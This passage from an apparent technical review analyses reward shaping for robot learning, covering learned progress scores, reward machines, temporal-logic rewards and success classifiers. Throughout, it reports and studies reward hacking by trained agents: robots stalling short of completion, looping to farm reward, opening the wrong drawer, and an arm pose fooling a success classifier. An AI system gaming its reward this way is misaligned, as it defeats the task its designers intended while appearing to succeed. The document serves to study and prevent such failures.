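Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential to the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η. They proved that learning converges in small, table-based problems if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. But on 40 Atari games, the best overall results came from an η of about 2, far above that limit. Their game-by-game comparison favours the method because it uses the best of six non-zero η values for each game. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the method's results as better in some environments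 and worse in others.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the protection to novelty bonuses, like the one that kept the Pokémon agent watching animated water, by converting them into a potential. According to Bahrpeyma, the method preserves the optimal policies if the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. In effect, it subtracts the agent's bonuses at the end of the episode, so the agent can't gain by collecting more of them.

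Because of discounting, cancelling a 1-point bonus a thousand steps later takes a penalty of about 23,000 points at γ = 0.99, which a learning algorithm may handle badly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that instead corrects the bonus at each step, using the agent's own estimates of which actions are good for the task. Bahrpeyma reports that this kept the benefit of novelty bonuses in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than exploration without a bonus. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

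*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that an earlier method for turning rewards into potentials could change the optimal policy, despite claims that it would not. They proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero, so that only the task reward remains by the end of training.

Results on legged robots are mixed as well. *MAPL* (2026) learns a reward function from preferences about several aspects of a robot's movement and rewards the agent for changes in the function's value. Rewarding the agent for the value itself slowed training and worsened final performance on all four locomotion tasks. But when the researchers rewarded changes in the value of two competing learned reward functions, training often stalled early or became unstable. They suspect that those functions were too poorly structured to serve as potentials.

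*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and cites the 2012 extension as assurance that the optimal policies stay the same. In Bahrpeyma's narrower reading, if a potential depends on what the learner has done so far, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes that history and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. A designer can avoid part of this difficulty by updating the potential only between episodes. The shaping rewards then cancel within each episode as they would with a fixed potential, but the agent still has to adjust its estimates after every update.

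## Progress scores learned from images

A potential function is especially hard to write for a physical robot folding a shirt, because the robot has only camera images and no simple formula describes how well a shirt is folded. During 2025 and 2026, many robotics researchers therefore turned to *progress models*, which use images of a robot's work to score how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. How designers turn that score into reward mostly determines whether the robot can gain reward by waiting or looping.

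### Why hand-written rewards fell short

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hand-written reward can track progress only if a program has access to the right variables, such as the positions of objects. In real scenes those variables are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

Researchers have been learning rewards from demonstration videos since at least 2017. Newer reward models mostly build on large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A designer can describe the task in a sentence and use the same model to score a robot that stacks cups and one that inserts a plug.

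### Learning progress from videos of successful work

The easiest training labels to produce are based on elapsed time. In a 20-second video of a robot completing its task, the image at 5 seconds gets a label of 0.25 and the image at 15 seconds gets 0.75, so nobody has to watch the video to label it. The model learns to predict the label from the image and the instruction.

But a robot can spend time without making progress. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper and falls back onto the table. Clock labels keep rising through the fall, so a model trained on them may reward the action that dropped the cup. It is easier to judge that the fall reduced progress than to judge how much progress remains. Nie and colleagues therefore had people and a vision-language model mark where progress stalled, fell back or recovered in recordings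 of real robots. They trained their model on both these comparisons and clock labels.

They tested three versions on 46 recordings in which a robot lost progress and never regained it. The version trained only on clock labels satisfied 42% of the comparisons, the version trained on both clock labels and comparisons satisfied 54%, and the version trained only on comparisons satisfied 59%. However, the comparison-only version's scores varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, too little to guide a robot. Even the version trained on both often failed to register lost progress.

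Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use human judgment to correct progress scores based on elapsed time. Annotators mark the images that divide each successful video into steps, and each step covers an equal share of the progress scale, however long it took. The model receives images of the start, the goal, and the robot's surroundings before and after an action. It predicts a *hop*, which is the share of the remaining distance that the robot gained or the share of the covered distance that it lost. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 is a hop of +25%, because 0.4 remained, and moving back is a hop of −14%, because the robot had covered 0.7. The training set contained 35 million examples, drawn from about 3,400 hours of robot and human video.

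Successful videos also contain few of the mistakes that an untrained robot makes. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced mistakes in simulation by shifting the gripper so that it closed on air, turning off collision avoidance, or rotating the arm until the object fell. The progress label rises until the mistake and then declines. Including failed attempts in the training data cut the model's average error from 0.131 to 0.081. On real robot footage, the average error was still 0.26, more than twice the difference between a score of 0.9 and the score of 1 for a finished task.

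### Paying the score or paying the change

Suppose a robot has pushed a plug most of the way into a socket, the score is 0.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the program gives the score as the reward at every step, holding the plug there forever gives a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Finishing on the next step gives a return of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy is therefore to hold the plug still just short of the end, which is a reward loop one step long.

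If the program rewards only the change in the score, the robot gets 0 for waiting and 0.1 for finishing. As with a potential, the changes cancel when the robot pulls the plug out and pushes it back in, so the undiscounted total can't exceed 1. This limit holds even when the model's scores are wrong, because the program uses the same score for the end of one step and the start of the next.

The limit disappears if a model predicts changes in progress directly and the program uses each prediction as the reward for that step. Suppose the model predicts +0.10 for pushing the plug in and −0.08 for pulling it out the same distance. Each lap of pushing in and pulling out then earns 0.02 and leaves the plug where it started. If a lap takes four steps, repeating it forever returns about 0.5, five times as much as finishing.

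Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a program infers progress from a chain of such comparisons. To limit this, Tan and colleagues calculate a progress score between 0 and 1 before giving any reward. The score is the average of three estimates: one adds the result of the latest comparison to the previous score, one compares the current images with the start, and one compares them with the goal. When they used only the first estimate, average success on three real tasks fell from 85% to 70%.

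### Does paying the change also reward stalling?

Tan and colleagues argue that even paying the change leads a robot to stall, which they call the "semantic trap". Their argument starts from the return of an episode with T steps, where Φ is the progress score:

G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

The terms in brackets run up to the step before the last. They look like a reward for having a high score at each step. Tan and colleagues let the episode go on forever, so the last term shrinks to zero. The starting score is the same for every policy, so only the terms in brackets can differ between policies. They conclude that the robot will do best by reaching a high-scoring state and staying there instead of completing the task.

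The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. For a robot that waits at 0.9 forever, the bracketed terms add up to the same 90 as before. Multiplying by 1 − γ, which is 0.01, gives 0.9, and subtracting the starting score of 0.9 leaves 0. If the robot could finish and then remain in the finished state, the middle term would approach 1, so finishing would still be better.

When success ends the episode, the argument's two assumptions, an infinite horizon and a last term of zero, also fail. A robot that finishes in one step has nothing in the brackets and a last term of 1, so its return is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In general, the last term equals the value of holding the final score forever. The robot therefore loses nothing by ending the episode, and each step of delay reduces the value of the final 0.1.

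Stalling can still be the best policy in some circumstances:

- **The program loses the last term.** If it resets the scene before scoring the final image, the score appears to fall from 0.9 to about 0, and finishing returns about −0.9.
- **The model undervalues success.** If the finished plug hides the socket from the camera and the model gives it 0.85, the last push loses 0.05 and waiting is better.
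- **The last move is risky.** Suppose a failed push jams the plug, drops the score to 0.2 and ends the episode. The robot then risks 0.7 to gain 0.1, so it should push only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. With a reward for success alone, any chance would be worth taking.

Tan and colleagues mention the last of these when they write that a robot may prefer a safe state to a risky attempt at completion. This is a good reason to avoid rewarding only the change in progress, especially for tasks such as inserting a plug. But it depends on the chance of failure and on how much progress a failure destroys, and their derivation includes neither.

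### Robo-Dopamine's remedy and results

Their remedy is potential-based shaping with the progress score as the potential, plus a reward of 1 for success:

r = (1 if the new score is at least 0.95, otherwise 0) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table compares this with the simpler rewards for the robot that starts at 0.9. As before, γ = 0.99 and the episode ends on success.

| What the program pays | Waiting forever | Finishing in one step |
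|---|---|---|
| The score at every step | 90 | 1 |
| The change in score | 0 | 0.1 |
| Robo-Dopamine's reward | −0.9 | 1.09 |
| The same, with the final potential set to 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

With Robo-Dopamine's reward, finishing earns about 2 points more than waiting. If the final potential is set to 0, the difference is exactly 1 point, the value of success. The risky push then also becomes worthwhile at any chance of success, because a robot that waits gradually loses its potential anyway.

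Tan and colleagues' proof again assumes that the episode never ends. When episodes do end, the full guarantee requires the final potential to be set to 0. Their published formula doesn't include this rule, but Nie and colleagues' reward does.

The guarantee also covers only success as the model measures it. A scene that looks 95% complete to the model earns the full point, even if the task is not that far along. In a separate test, the model correctly sorted 167 of 180 recordings of real robots into successes, partial successes and failures. Tan and colleagues recognize that a robot may reach unfamiliar scenes where the score is too high. They offer an optional check that compares the estimate based on the start with the estimate based on the goal and gives the new score little weight when the two disagree. With the setting they list for their simulations, estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 would reduce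 that weight to about 4%.

Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine on eight real tasks, including inserting a block, capping a pen and folding a towel. They report that success rose from near zero to about 95% within roughly 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time. In the results table, however, 150 is the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, so the last gains may have taken longer. A comparison system rewarded only for success reached 68%. In simulation, the two rewards ended almost level, at 81.0% and 79.9%, though Robo-Dopamine learned faster.

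The reward model needed only one demonstration of each new task, but the policies started from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person also corrected unsafe actions during training. In one recorded attempt, someone moved the target board while the robot was inserting a block. The progress score dropped sharply when the robot missed, and the robot then realigned the block and finished.

Nie and colleagues later tested the Robo-Dopamine model on four groups of simulated household tasks. Compared with a reward for success alone, Robo-Dopamine raised success from 47% to 58% in one group and from 27% to 32% in another. It made no difference in the third and lowered success slightly in the fourth. Their own model did better in all four, but it learned from about 20 recordings of each task, while Robo-Dopamine had one.

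### Scaling the score and paying only for new progress

Fang and colleagues use the score itself as a reward but scale it down. In their simulated tasks, the robot carries out five actions at a time. After each group, it receives a reward equal to the score multiplied by 5 and divided by the maximum number of steps in an episode. The progress rewards can therefore add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success.

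This makes waiting until time runs out worse than succeeding, since a whole episode at 0.9 returns at most 0.9. Finishing late can still return more than finishing early. Suppose an episode lasts up to 300 steps, or 60 groups of actions, and ends early on success. At a score of 0.9, waiting for one more group earns 0.9/60 = 0.015. If γ = 0.99 applies to each group, delaying the success reward by one group loses only about 0.01. The best policy is then to hold still at 0.9 and finish just before the limit. A stronger discount or a longer time limit would remove this incentive.

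On real robots, the program instead gives a reward of the score minus 1 after each group of actions, and leaves out the −1 when the task is complete. Waiting at a score of 0.9 now loses 0.1 each time, so the robot gains nothing by it. Robots trained with this reward succeeded 80% of the time at stacking cups and 70% at putting a ball in a basket, compared with 60% and 40% for the same training method without the progress score. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the improvements amount to two and three extra successes.

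*RARM*, published in June 2026, rewards a robot for progress only when it passes its previous best. It needs one video of a successful attempt, which it cuts into short overlapping clips numbered from 0 to 1 by their position in the video. During training, the model finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest movements. The robot gets a fixed reward only if the match is strong enough and the clip's number is higher than any reached so far.

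A robot that unfolds a shirt and folds it again therefore gains nothing from the second fold. It also loses nothing for unfolding the shirt, but it can't keep earning rewards by repeating the cycle, because the number of clips limits how often it can earn them. In simulation, the program also subtracts 0.5 per step and adds 5 for success, so a robot that waits loses points. Oddly, each advance earns the same amount whatever its size, so a robot that moves through ten clips in order earns more progress reward than one that jumps straight to the tenth.

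The program sets the threshold for a strong match by comparing the demonstration video's clips with one another to see how high a score each can get. It then accepts a match that falls within a fixed margin of that score. The researchers checked the effect on one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and 1.9 times as much without it. Four other progress models, under the same rule of rewarding only a new best, gave the failed attempt between 82% and 97% of the successful one's reward.

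After 90 training attempts on a real two-armed robot, policies trained with *RARM* folded the shirt in 25 of 30 tests, compared with 7 for policies rewarded only for success and 9 for those trained with Robometer, a widely used vision-language reward model. In another task, where one arm had to pass a container to the other, the Robometer policies succeeded 5 times and the success-only policies 14 times, which shows that a dense reward from a poor progress estimate can be worse than a sparse one.

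Rewarding only a new best score works badly when a task has repeated steps, and *RARM* lists this as a weakness. Zhang and colleagues explain why with the example of a robot that has to pick and place several objects. Its first and second picks look almost the same, so a model without memory may give them the same score. Under *RARM*'s rule, the second pick might then earn nothing even though the robot has made progress.

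### Stalling and oscillation on real robots

Tan and colleagues give the clearest report of stalling on physical robots. When they removed their shaping method on three real-world tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They write that the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there, which they take to confirm the semantic trap.

Tan and colleagues provide good evidence that robots stalled, but weak evidence about why. If the reward was the change in score, the robots weren't collecting it by standing still. They may have avoided a risky last move, or the last 0.1 may have been too small to distinguish from errors in the score. Tan and colleagues don't say whether the robots still received the point for success, or how many of the failed attempts ended in a stall.

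*Sight Over Site* (2025) describes a robot inspection policy that often turned on the spot during training until time ran out. The policy had a hand-written reward for moving closer to a good viewing position. Turning on the spot brings the robot no closer, so this was probably also a failure to learn, as with the agents that kept dropping their key. The designers added a reward term to encourage forward movement.

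Searches found no report of a physical robot moving back and forth to collect reward from a learned progress model. Researchers may have avoided the problem by rewarding changes in the score or new best scores, or they may not have recorded it. Papers on progress models usually report success rates, which don't distinguish a robot that oscillates until the time limit from one that drops the object.

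### Paying for the wrong object

A progress model can also mislead a robot without making it repeat actions. *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, examines robots that perform the right action on the wrong object. In its main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The robot succeeds if it opens the middle drawer at least 54 mm. If it fails at that but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers count a wrong-object failure.

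They started from a policy trained on demonstrations, which succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. They then trained copies of it with different rewards, for 5,040 episodes per run. One reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, and another was a grade from 1 to 5 from RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model. Both were given once, at the end of the episode. A third reward followed Robometer's published recipe, which rewards progress at every step, subtracts a penalty, and ends the episode when Robometer predicts that the robot has succeeded. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's exact measurement of the middle drawer.

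| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

All three visual rewards made the robot better at its task and more likely to open the wrong drawer. Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures made little progress and scored low. Training replaced some of them with higher-scoring attempts, including both successes and wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures could therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes.

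The usual checks would have missed the problem, because success went up during training and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the comparison included only wrong-object failures, it scored the success higher just 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The problem carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials for each group, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts, compared with 24% for policies trained with Robometer and 10% for policies trained on the simulator's measurement.

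In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only when the decoy was in that position. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two tested, where success reached 88% and 84%.

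These predictions suggest that a designer can check the reward before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts. For the drawer, the designer sees whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than all attempts together. For stacking, where the robot chooses between two cubes, the designer compares those failures with successful stacks instead. This check gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training.

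The repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each episode, the program copies the simulated scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the images again. If the robot stacked the decoy, the new images show the decoy back on the table and nothing on the block, so the score is low. In the arrangement where training had gone wrong, training with these images raised stacking success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong-object stacks. Rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back did not help.

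On the drawer task, the same repair raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results from the simulator's measurement. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of attempts instead of 24%. The repair needs a simulator during training, because nobody can easily reset part of a real scene after every attempt. It would also give misleading images when the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle.

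Opening the wrong drawer is reward hacking without repetition. With Robometer and RoboReward-8B, the robot received one score per episode and couldn't earn more by opening the drawer again. Rewarding changes, subtracting lost progress or giving each reward only once would not have helped, because the model gave a high score to the wrong result.

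## Paying once: rewards with memory and rewards for the final state

In *RARM*, a robot earned nothing for folding a shirt a second time, because the program kept a record of the robot's best progress so far. The sorting robot needs a similar record if it is to earn only one point per object. A designer can avoid keeping a record by giving no reward until the episode ends.

### Why the current scene isn't enough

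Suppose the robot holds a can over the recycling bin and lets go. The can may have come from the table, or the robot may have just taken it out of this same bin. The scene before, the action and the scene afterwards are the same in both cases, so a reward calculated from these alone can't be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Researchers call a reward of this kind *Markov*. To give a point for each object only once, the program also needs a record of which objects it has already given points for. The record has one yes-or-no entry per object, so ten objects have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. If the objects are interchangeable, the program only needs to store the highest number sorted so far, which has 11 possible values, from 0 to 10.

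The sorting task needs no memory, because one look at the bins shows whether it is complete. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some other tasks, no Markov reward works. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both. For all three acceptable policies to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, which makes the forbidden policy optimal too. The designer can avoid this conflict by letting the acceptable policies earn different returns, but that does not work for some other tasks.

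### A reward machine for two objects

In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues keep the record in a small automaton that runs alongside the robot. A *reward machine* has a finite set of states with a starting state, usually one or more final states, and two rules. One rule gives the next state from the current state and the events that have just happened, and the other gives the reward. A separate program, the *labelling function*, detects the events.

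Here is a machine for a can and a cup, with a bonus B for finishing. "Counted" means the agent has already received the point for that object.

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counted | Robot sorts the can | Can counted | 1 |
| Nothing counted | Robot sorts the cup | Cup counted | 1 |
| Can counted | Robot sorts the cup while the can is in its bin | Finished | 1 + B |
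| Can counted | Robot sorts the cup while the can is out of its bin | Both counted | 1 |
| Cup counted | Robot sorts the can while the cup is in its bin | Finished | 1 + B |
| Cup counted | Robot sorts the can while the cup is out of its bin | Both counted | 1 |
| Both counted | Both objects are in their bins | Finished | B |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and earns no reward. The state "both counted" covers the case where a robot sorts the can, takes it out again and then sorts the cup. The robot has earned a point for each object, but the can is back on the table. Without this state, the robot would receive the bonus for an unfinished task.

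Suppose the can is in its bin and only the cup is left. Finishing returns γ²(1 + B), as it did when every placement earned a point. Taking the can out and putting it back triggers no transition, so looping forever returns 0 instead of 24.4 at γ = 0.99. Making one loop before finishing multiplies the return by γ⁴, or 0.96. The robot therefore does best by finishing at once, even without a bonus.

Unlike a charge for removing objects, this reward doesn't depend on detecting removals. It also doesn't penalise the robot when it takes an object out for a good reason, such as reaching another one underneath.

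A reward machine doesn't prevent farming by itself. A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward, including one that gives a point for every placement. The machine above is safe because every rewarded transition leads to a state that the robot can't undo. If a machine's rewards are plain numbers, a designer can look for loops that can be farmed by adding up the rewards around each loop in the diagram.

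The policy also needs the machine's state as an input. Otherwise the same image and action would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the robot couldn't predict which. With that input the reward is Markov again, so ordinary learning algorithms work.

To learn more from each action, Toro Icarte and colleagues also calculate what it would have earned in every other state of the reward machine, and train the policy on those results too. A robot earns nothing for re-sorting a can that has already been counted, but it still learns how to sort an uncounted one.

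### Stacking and sorting blocks from camera images

Camacho, Varley and colleagues, in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), tried reward machines on a simulated robot arm with an overhead view of its workspace. Each action was a pick or a place at a chosen point in the image. The arm learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-value of every action. One task was to stack two blocks, and another, called kitting, was to put three coloured blocks in their own places on a fixture, which is close to sorting.

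The researchers built each machine from demonstrations and compared four versions of the algorithm. The plain version received a reward only at the goal. The second received shaping rewards from the machine, the third received the machine's state as an extra input, and the fourth received both.

On the kitting task, the full version learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. Deep Q-learning with only shaping took 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and the version with only the extra input never learned a good policy. The full version therefore needed one-fifth as many steps as the version with only shaping, although the paper's abstract reports a sixfold reduction.

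Stacking two identical red blocks shows why adding the machine's state as an input helped. The arm should pick when both blocks are on the table and place when one is in the gripper, but the images of these two situations differ only in the number of blocks on the table. Without the machine's state, the network's estimated values were −0.073 for the best pick and −0.090 for the best place, close enough that it sometimes chose the wrong action. With the machine's state, they were −0.021 and −0.152. When one block was larger than the other, shaping alone was enough.

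The machine's state in this experiment depended only on the current scene, so the experiment doesn't test whether memory stops farming. The rewards were potential-based, with a potential of γ raised to the number of moves left. With the discount factor γ set to 0.7, as it was for stacking, an arm that puts its block back on the table loses 0.357 and earns 0 for picking it up again. The loop therefore loses reward even though the machine keeps no record of the past.

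### One formula for a whole episode

A designer can also write the task as a logical formula and have a program turn it into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) does this with *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not".

For the sorting task, the formula could be:

eventually always (can in its bin and cup in its bin)

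To get a number, the program first measures how far each object is inside its bin, with a negative value for an object outside. "And" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value from a given moment onwards, and "eventually" takes the largest value over all starting moments. If each bin has a radius of 10 cm and the objects end up 2 cm and 7 cm from the centres, the margins are 8 cm and 3 cm, and the reward for the episode is 3. If the cup instead ends up 25 cm from the centre of its bin, the reward is −15, so a near miss still scores higher than a bad one.

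In an episode of fixed length, the value of "eventually always" depends only on the final state. A stretch that starts earlier also includes the last moment, so its smallest value can't be higher than the value at the end. The robot can therefore take the can out and put it back fifty times without changing the reward. With "eventually" alone, the robot could sort everything, tip it out again and still get the reward. The formula "eventually the can is in its bin, and eventually the cup is in its bin" wouldn't require both to be there at the same time.

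Li and colleagues also used a formula that forbids repetition directly. A simulated arm had to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them. Read literally, the formula even forbids staying at a goal for a second step. A similar rule for sorting would stop the robot from correcting its mistakes.

The formula reward clearly beat two hand-written rewards on that task, and on a simpler task it did about as well as a carefully tuned one. These comparisons favour it somewhat, because the researchers scored every policy by how well it satisfied the formula.

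Their test on a physical robot is easier to interpret. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required it to avoid hitting the table or toaster, reach the slot, and keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts, each about six seconds long. The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. A policy trained on a weighted sum of distances and gripper errors failed because it never learned when to let go. The researchers tuned those weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a real robot was infeasible, so better weights might have worked.

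One drawback is that "and" counts only the worst part of the task. While the cup is 15 cm outside its bin, moving the can closer to its own bin earns no reward. Parts measured in different units also need rescaling, or one will dominate.

### Paying only for the final state

The simplest reward, as in Google's waste-sorting project, is 1 if every object is in its bin when the episode ends and 0 otherwise. It needs no formula and no record of what has already been rewarded, and an agent can't earn extra reward by repeating actions within the episode.

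With ten objects, this reward is the same whether the robot sorts nine or none. A designer can instead give a point for each object in its bin at the end, so repeating a loop still earns nothing extra. But if the robot decides when to stop, it may stop before sorting everything. At γ = 0.99, waiting for ten points is better than taking nine now only if the last object takes 10 steps or fewer. The robot would leave the wedged object, which takes 40 steps, on the table.

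A final reward is also sparse, but *hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the robot learn from its failures. The policy receives its goal as an input, for example "can in the recycling bin". If the can ends up in the compost bin, the program stores the attempt twice, once as a failure at the original goal and once as a success at the goal "can in the compost bin". The robot learns to put a can in a bin before it has ever put one in the right bin. This works poorly if the robot never moves the can, since the only goal it reaches is leaving the can where it is.

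The program still has to detect whether the robot reached a goal. If it has only camera images, a designer can train a *success classifier* on pictures of finished and unfinished work and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, shows how this can fail. A robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker found an odd way of moving its arm that raised the estimate to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The training pictures of unfinished work had not included that arm position.

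One repair is to use the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. The program alternates between improving the policy and retraining the classifier to tell the designer's success images from images of the robot's latest attempts. Once the robot finds a trick, the program labels images of it as failures. The weakness is that the program also labels the robot's real successes as failures.

The method originally needed thousands of success images. Singh and colleagues reduced this to about 80 by having the robot request labels from a person for 25 to 75 of its own images during training. Physical robots then learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over a box, each in about one to four hours.

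A classifier is safest when the program uses it once, at the end. If the robot receives the estimated probability as a reward at every step, it can collect more reward by stalling, as with learned progress scores.

### When the event detector is wrong

A reward machine needs more accurate detectors than a final reward does, because an error can persist. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot finds iron pyrite and assigns a 60% probability to its being gold. A program that accepts any event with a probability above 50% moves the machine to the "has gold" state, and every later step starts from that mistake.

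Keeping a probability for each state of the machine can go wrong in another way, though it seems more cautious. If the program treats each dig in the same spot as independent evidence, its belief that the robot has gold rises from 60% to 84% after a second dig and 99% after a fifth. The extra digs add no evidence, because the robot is making the same mistake each time. If the robot earned reward in proportion to this belief, it could gain by digging up pyrite repeatedly, though never more than the value of one piece of gold.

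For the sorting robot, misidentifying an object would be worse. Suppose the program loses track of the can when the robot lifts it out, and one time in ten registers it as a new object. The record has no entry for the new object, so the robot earns another point. Each loop then earns 0.1 points on average, and the robot may learn to raise that rate, perhaps by turning the can's label away from the camera. A cap of ten points for ten objects would eventually end the farming, but the robot could earn all ten points from one can.

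False detections can also end an episode too soon. If a detector wrongly reports "finished" in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report passes 50% after 69 steps. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, where an agent had to deliver coffee in a simulated office. With noise in all the relevant sensors, belief in the final state built up over the episode and could end it early. A reward machine learned from the noisy data did better than the correct hand-written one because its belief in the final state built up more slowly.

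Vision-language models can now act as the detectors, with mixed results. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a drawer and a window and lock both. The arm succeeded 97% of the time when trained with perfect labels. With labels from the model, which was unreliable at recognising a closed drawer or window, it succeeded 53% of the time when the program carefully estimated the machine's state and 16% when the program treated every label as correct. On the three other tasks with this arm, training with the model's labels and the careful estimate worked as well as training with perfect labels.

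Policies put a cube in the drawer in 2% of attempts when trained by asking a vision-language model only whether the whole task was complete, compared with 87% when trained with the reward machine. This doesn't show that final rewards are worse in general, since the reward-machine policies also received shaping rewards and the machine's state.

### Who writes the machine?

Writing a machine by hand takes effort, so researchers have tried to automate it. Parac, Nodari and colleagues infer the machine from records of the events that detectors reported in successful, failed and unfinished episodes. Agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with hand-written ones on most tasks, but took longer to train. The tasks were small simulations. The method also assumes that each episode's outcome is known for certain, so it still depends on a reliable judge of the final state.

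Language models can write a reward machine from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM* (2025), Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues had one model write the machine and the code for its event detectors while another criticised the result. A person could also check it. Agents trained with these machines succeeded more often than agents with sparse rewards on most of the simulated robot tasks. The team also had several smaller models write machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks and used a language model to judge whether the results were correct. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and one model was better at writing the machine than the detector code.

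Parac and Ardon compared such machines with expert-written ones. The two were equivalent in 114 of 120 runs, and in the other six the machine was malformed. A program can usually catch a malformed machine, but a well-formed one could still contain a loop that gains reward. The robots were trained on the expert-written machines, so the result doesn't show how a robot behaves when a language model's mistake goes unnoticed.

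### Tasks that never end

If a cleaning robot can earn a point for each patch of floor only once, it has no reason to keep the floor clean after the first round. If it can earn the point again whenever the patch gets dirty, it can gain by making the mess itself. With a reward for a clean floor at the end of each day, the robot could leave all the cleaning until the last hour.

The designer could instead reward the condition of the floor at every step. Suppose the floor has 100 patches and the robot earns 0.01 per step for each clean one. If the robot dirties a patch and cleans it two steps later, it loses 0.02. But this reward requires a view of the whole floor at every step. If the program counts only the dirt that the robot sees, the robot can gain by staying out of dirty rooms.

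A reward machine can also run without a final state. In one of Parac and Ardon's grid tasks, agents had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly in that order, and they completed as many rounds as agents trained with perfect labels. For a cleaning robot, the machine could give a point for leaving each room clean and make the entrance's point available again only after all the other rooms. The robot could no longer earn a point every minute at the entrance, and a neglected room would delay every later reward until the robot cleaned it.

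Such a machine can't count without limit, because it has a fixed number of states. It can easily hold a record of ten objects on a tray. A robot at a conveyor belt that brings new objects all day would need either a record that keeps growing or a rule for when to forget an object. With such a rule, the robot could put a forgotten object back on the belt and earn the point for it again.

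## Testing a reward, and why tests miss loops

Designers who use penalties, potentials or reward machines still have to choose numbers. Most designers do this by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward by trial and error.

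### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in research, or had passed an in-depth course that covered it. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

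Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each reward and checked how well it did at the real task in every placement of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16, or 53%, were misspecified.

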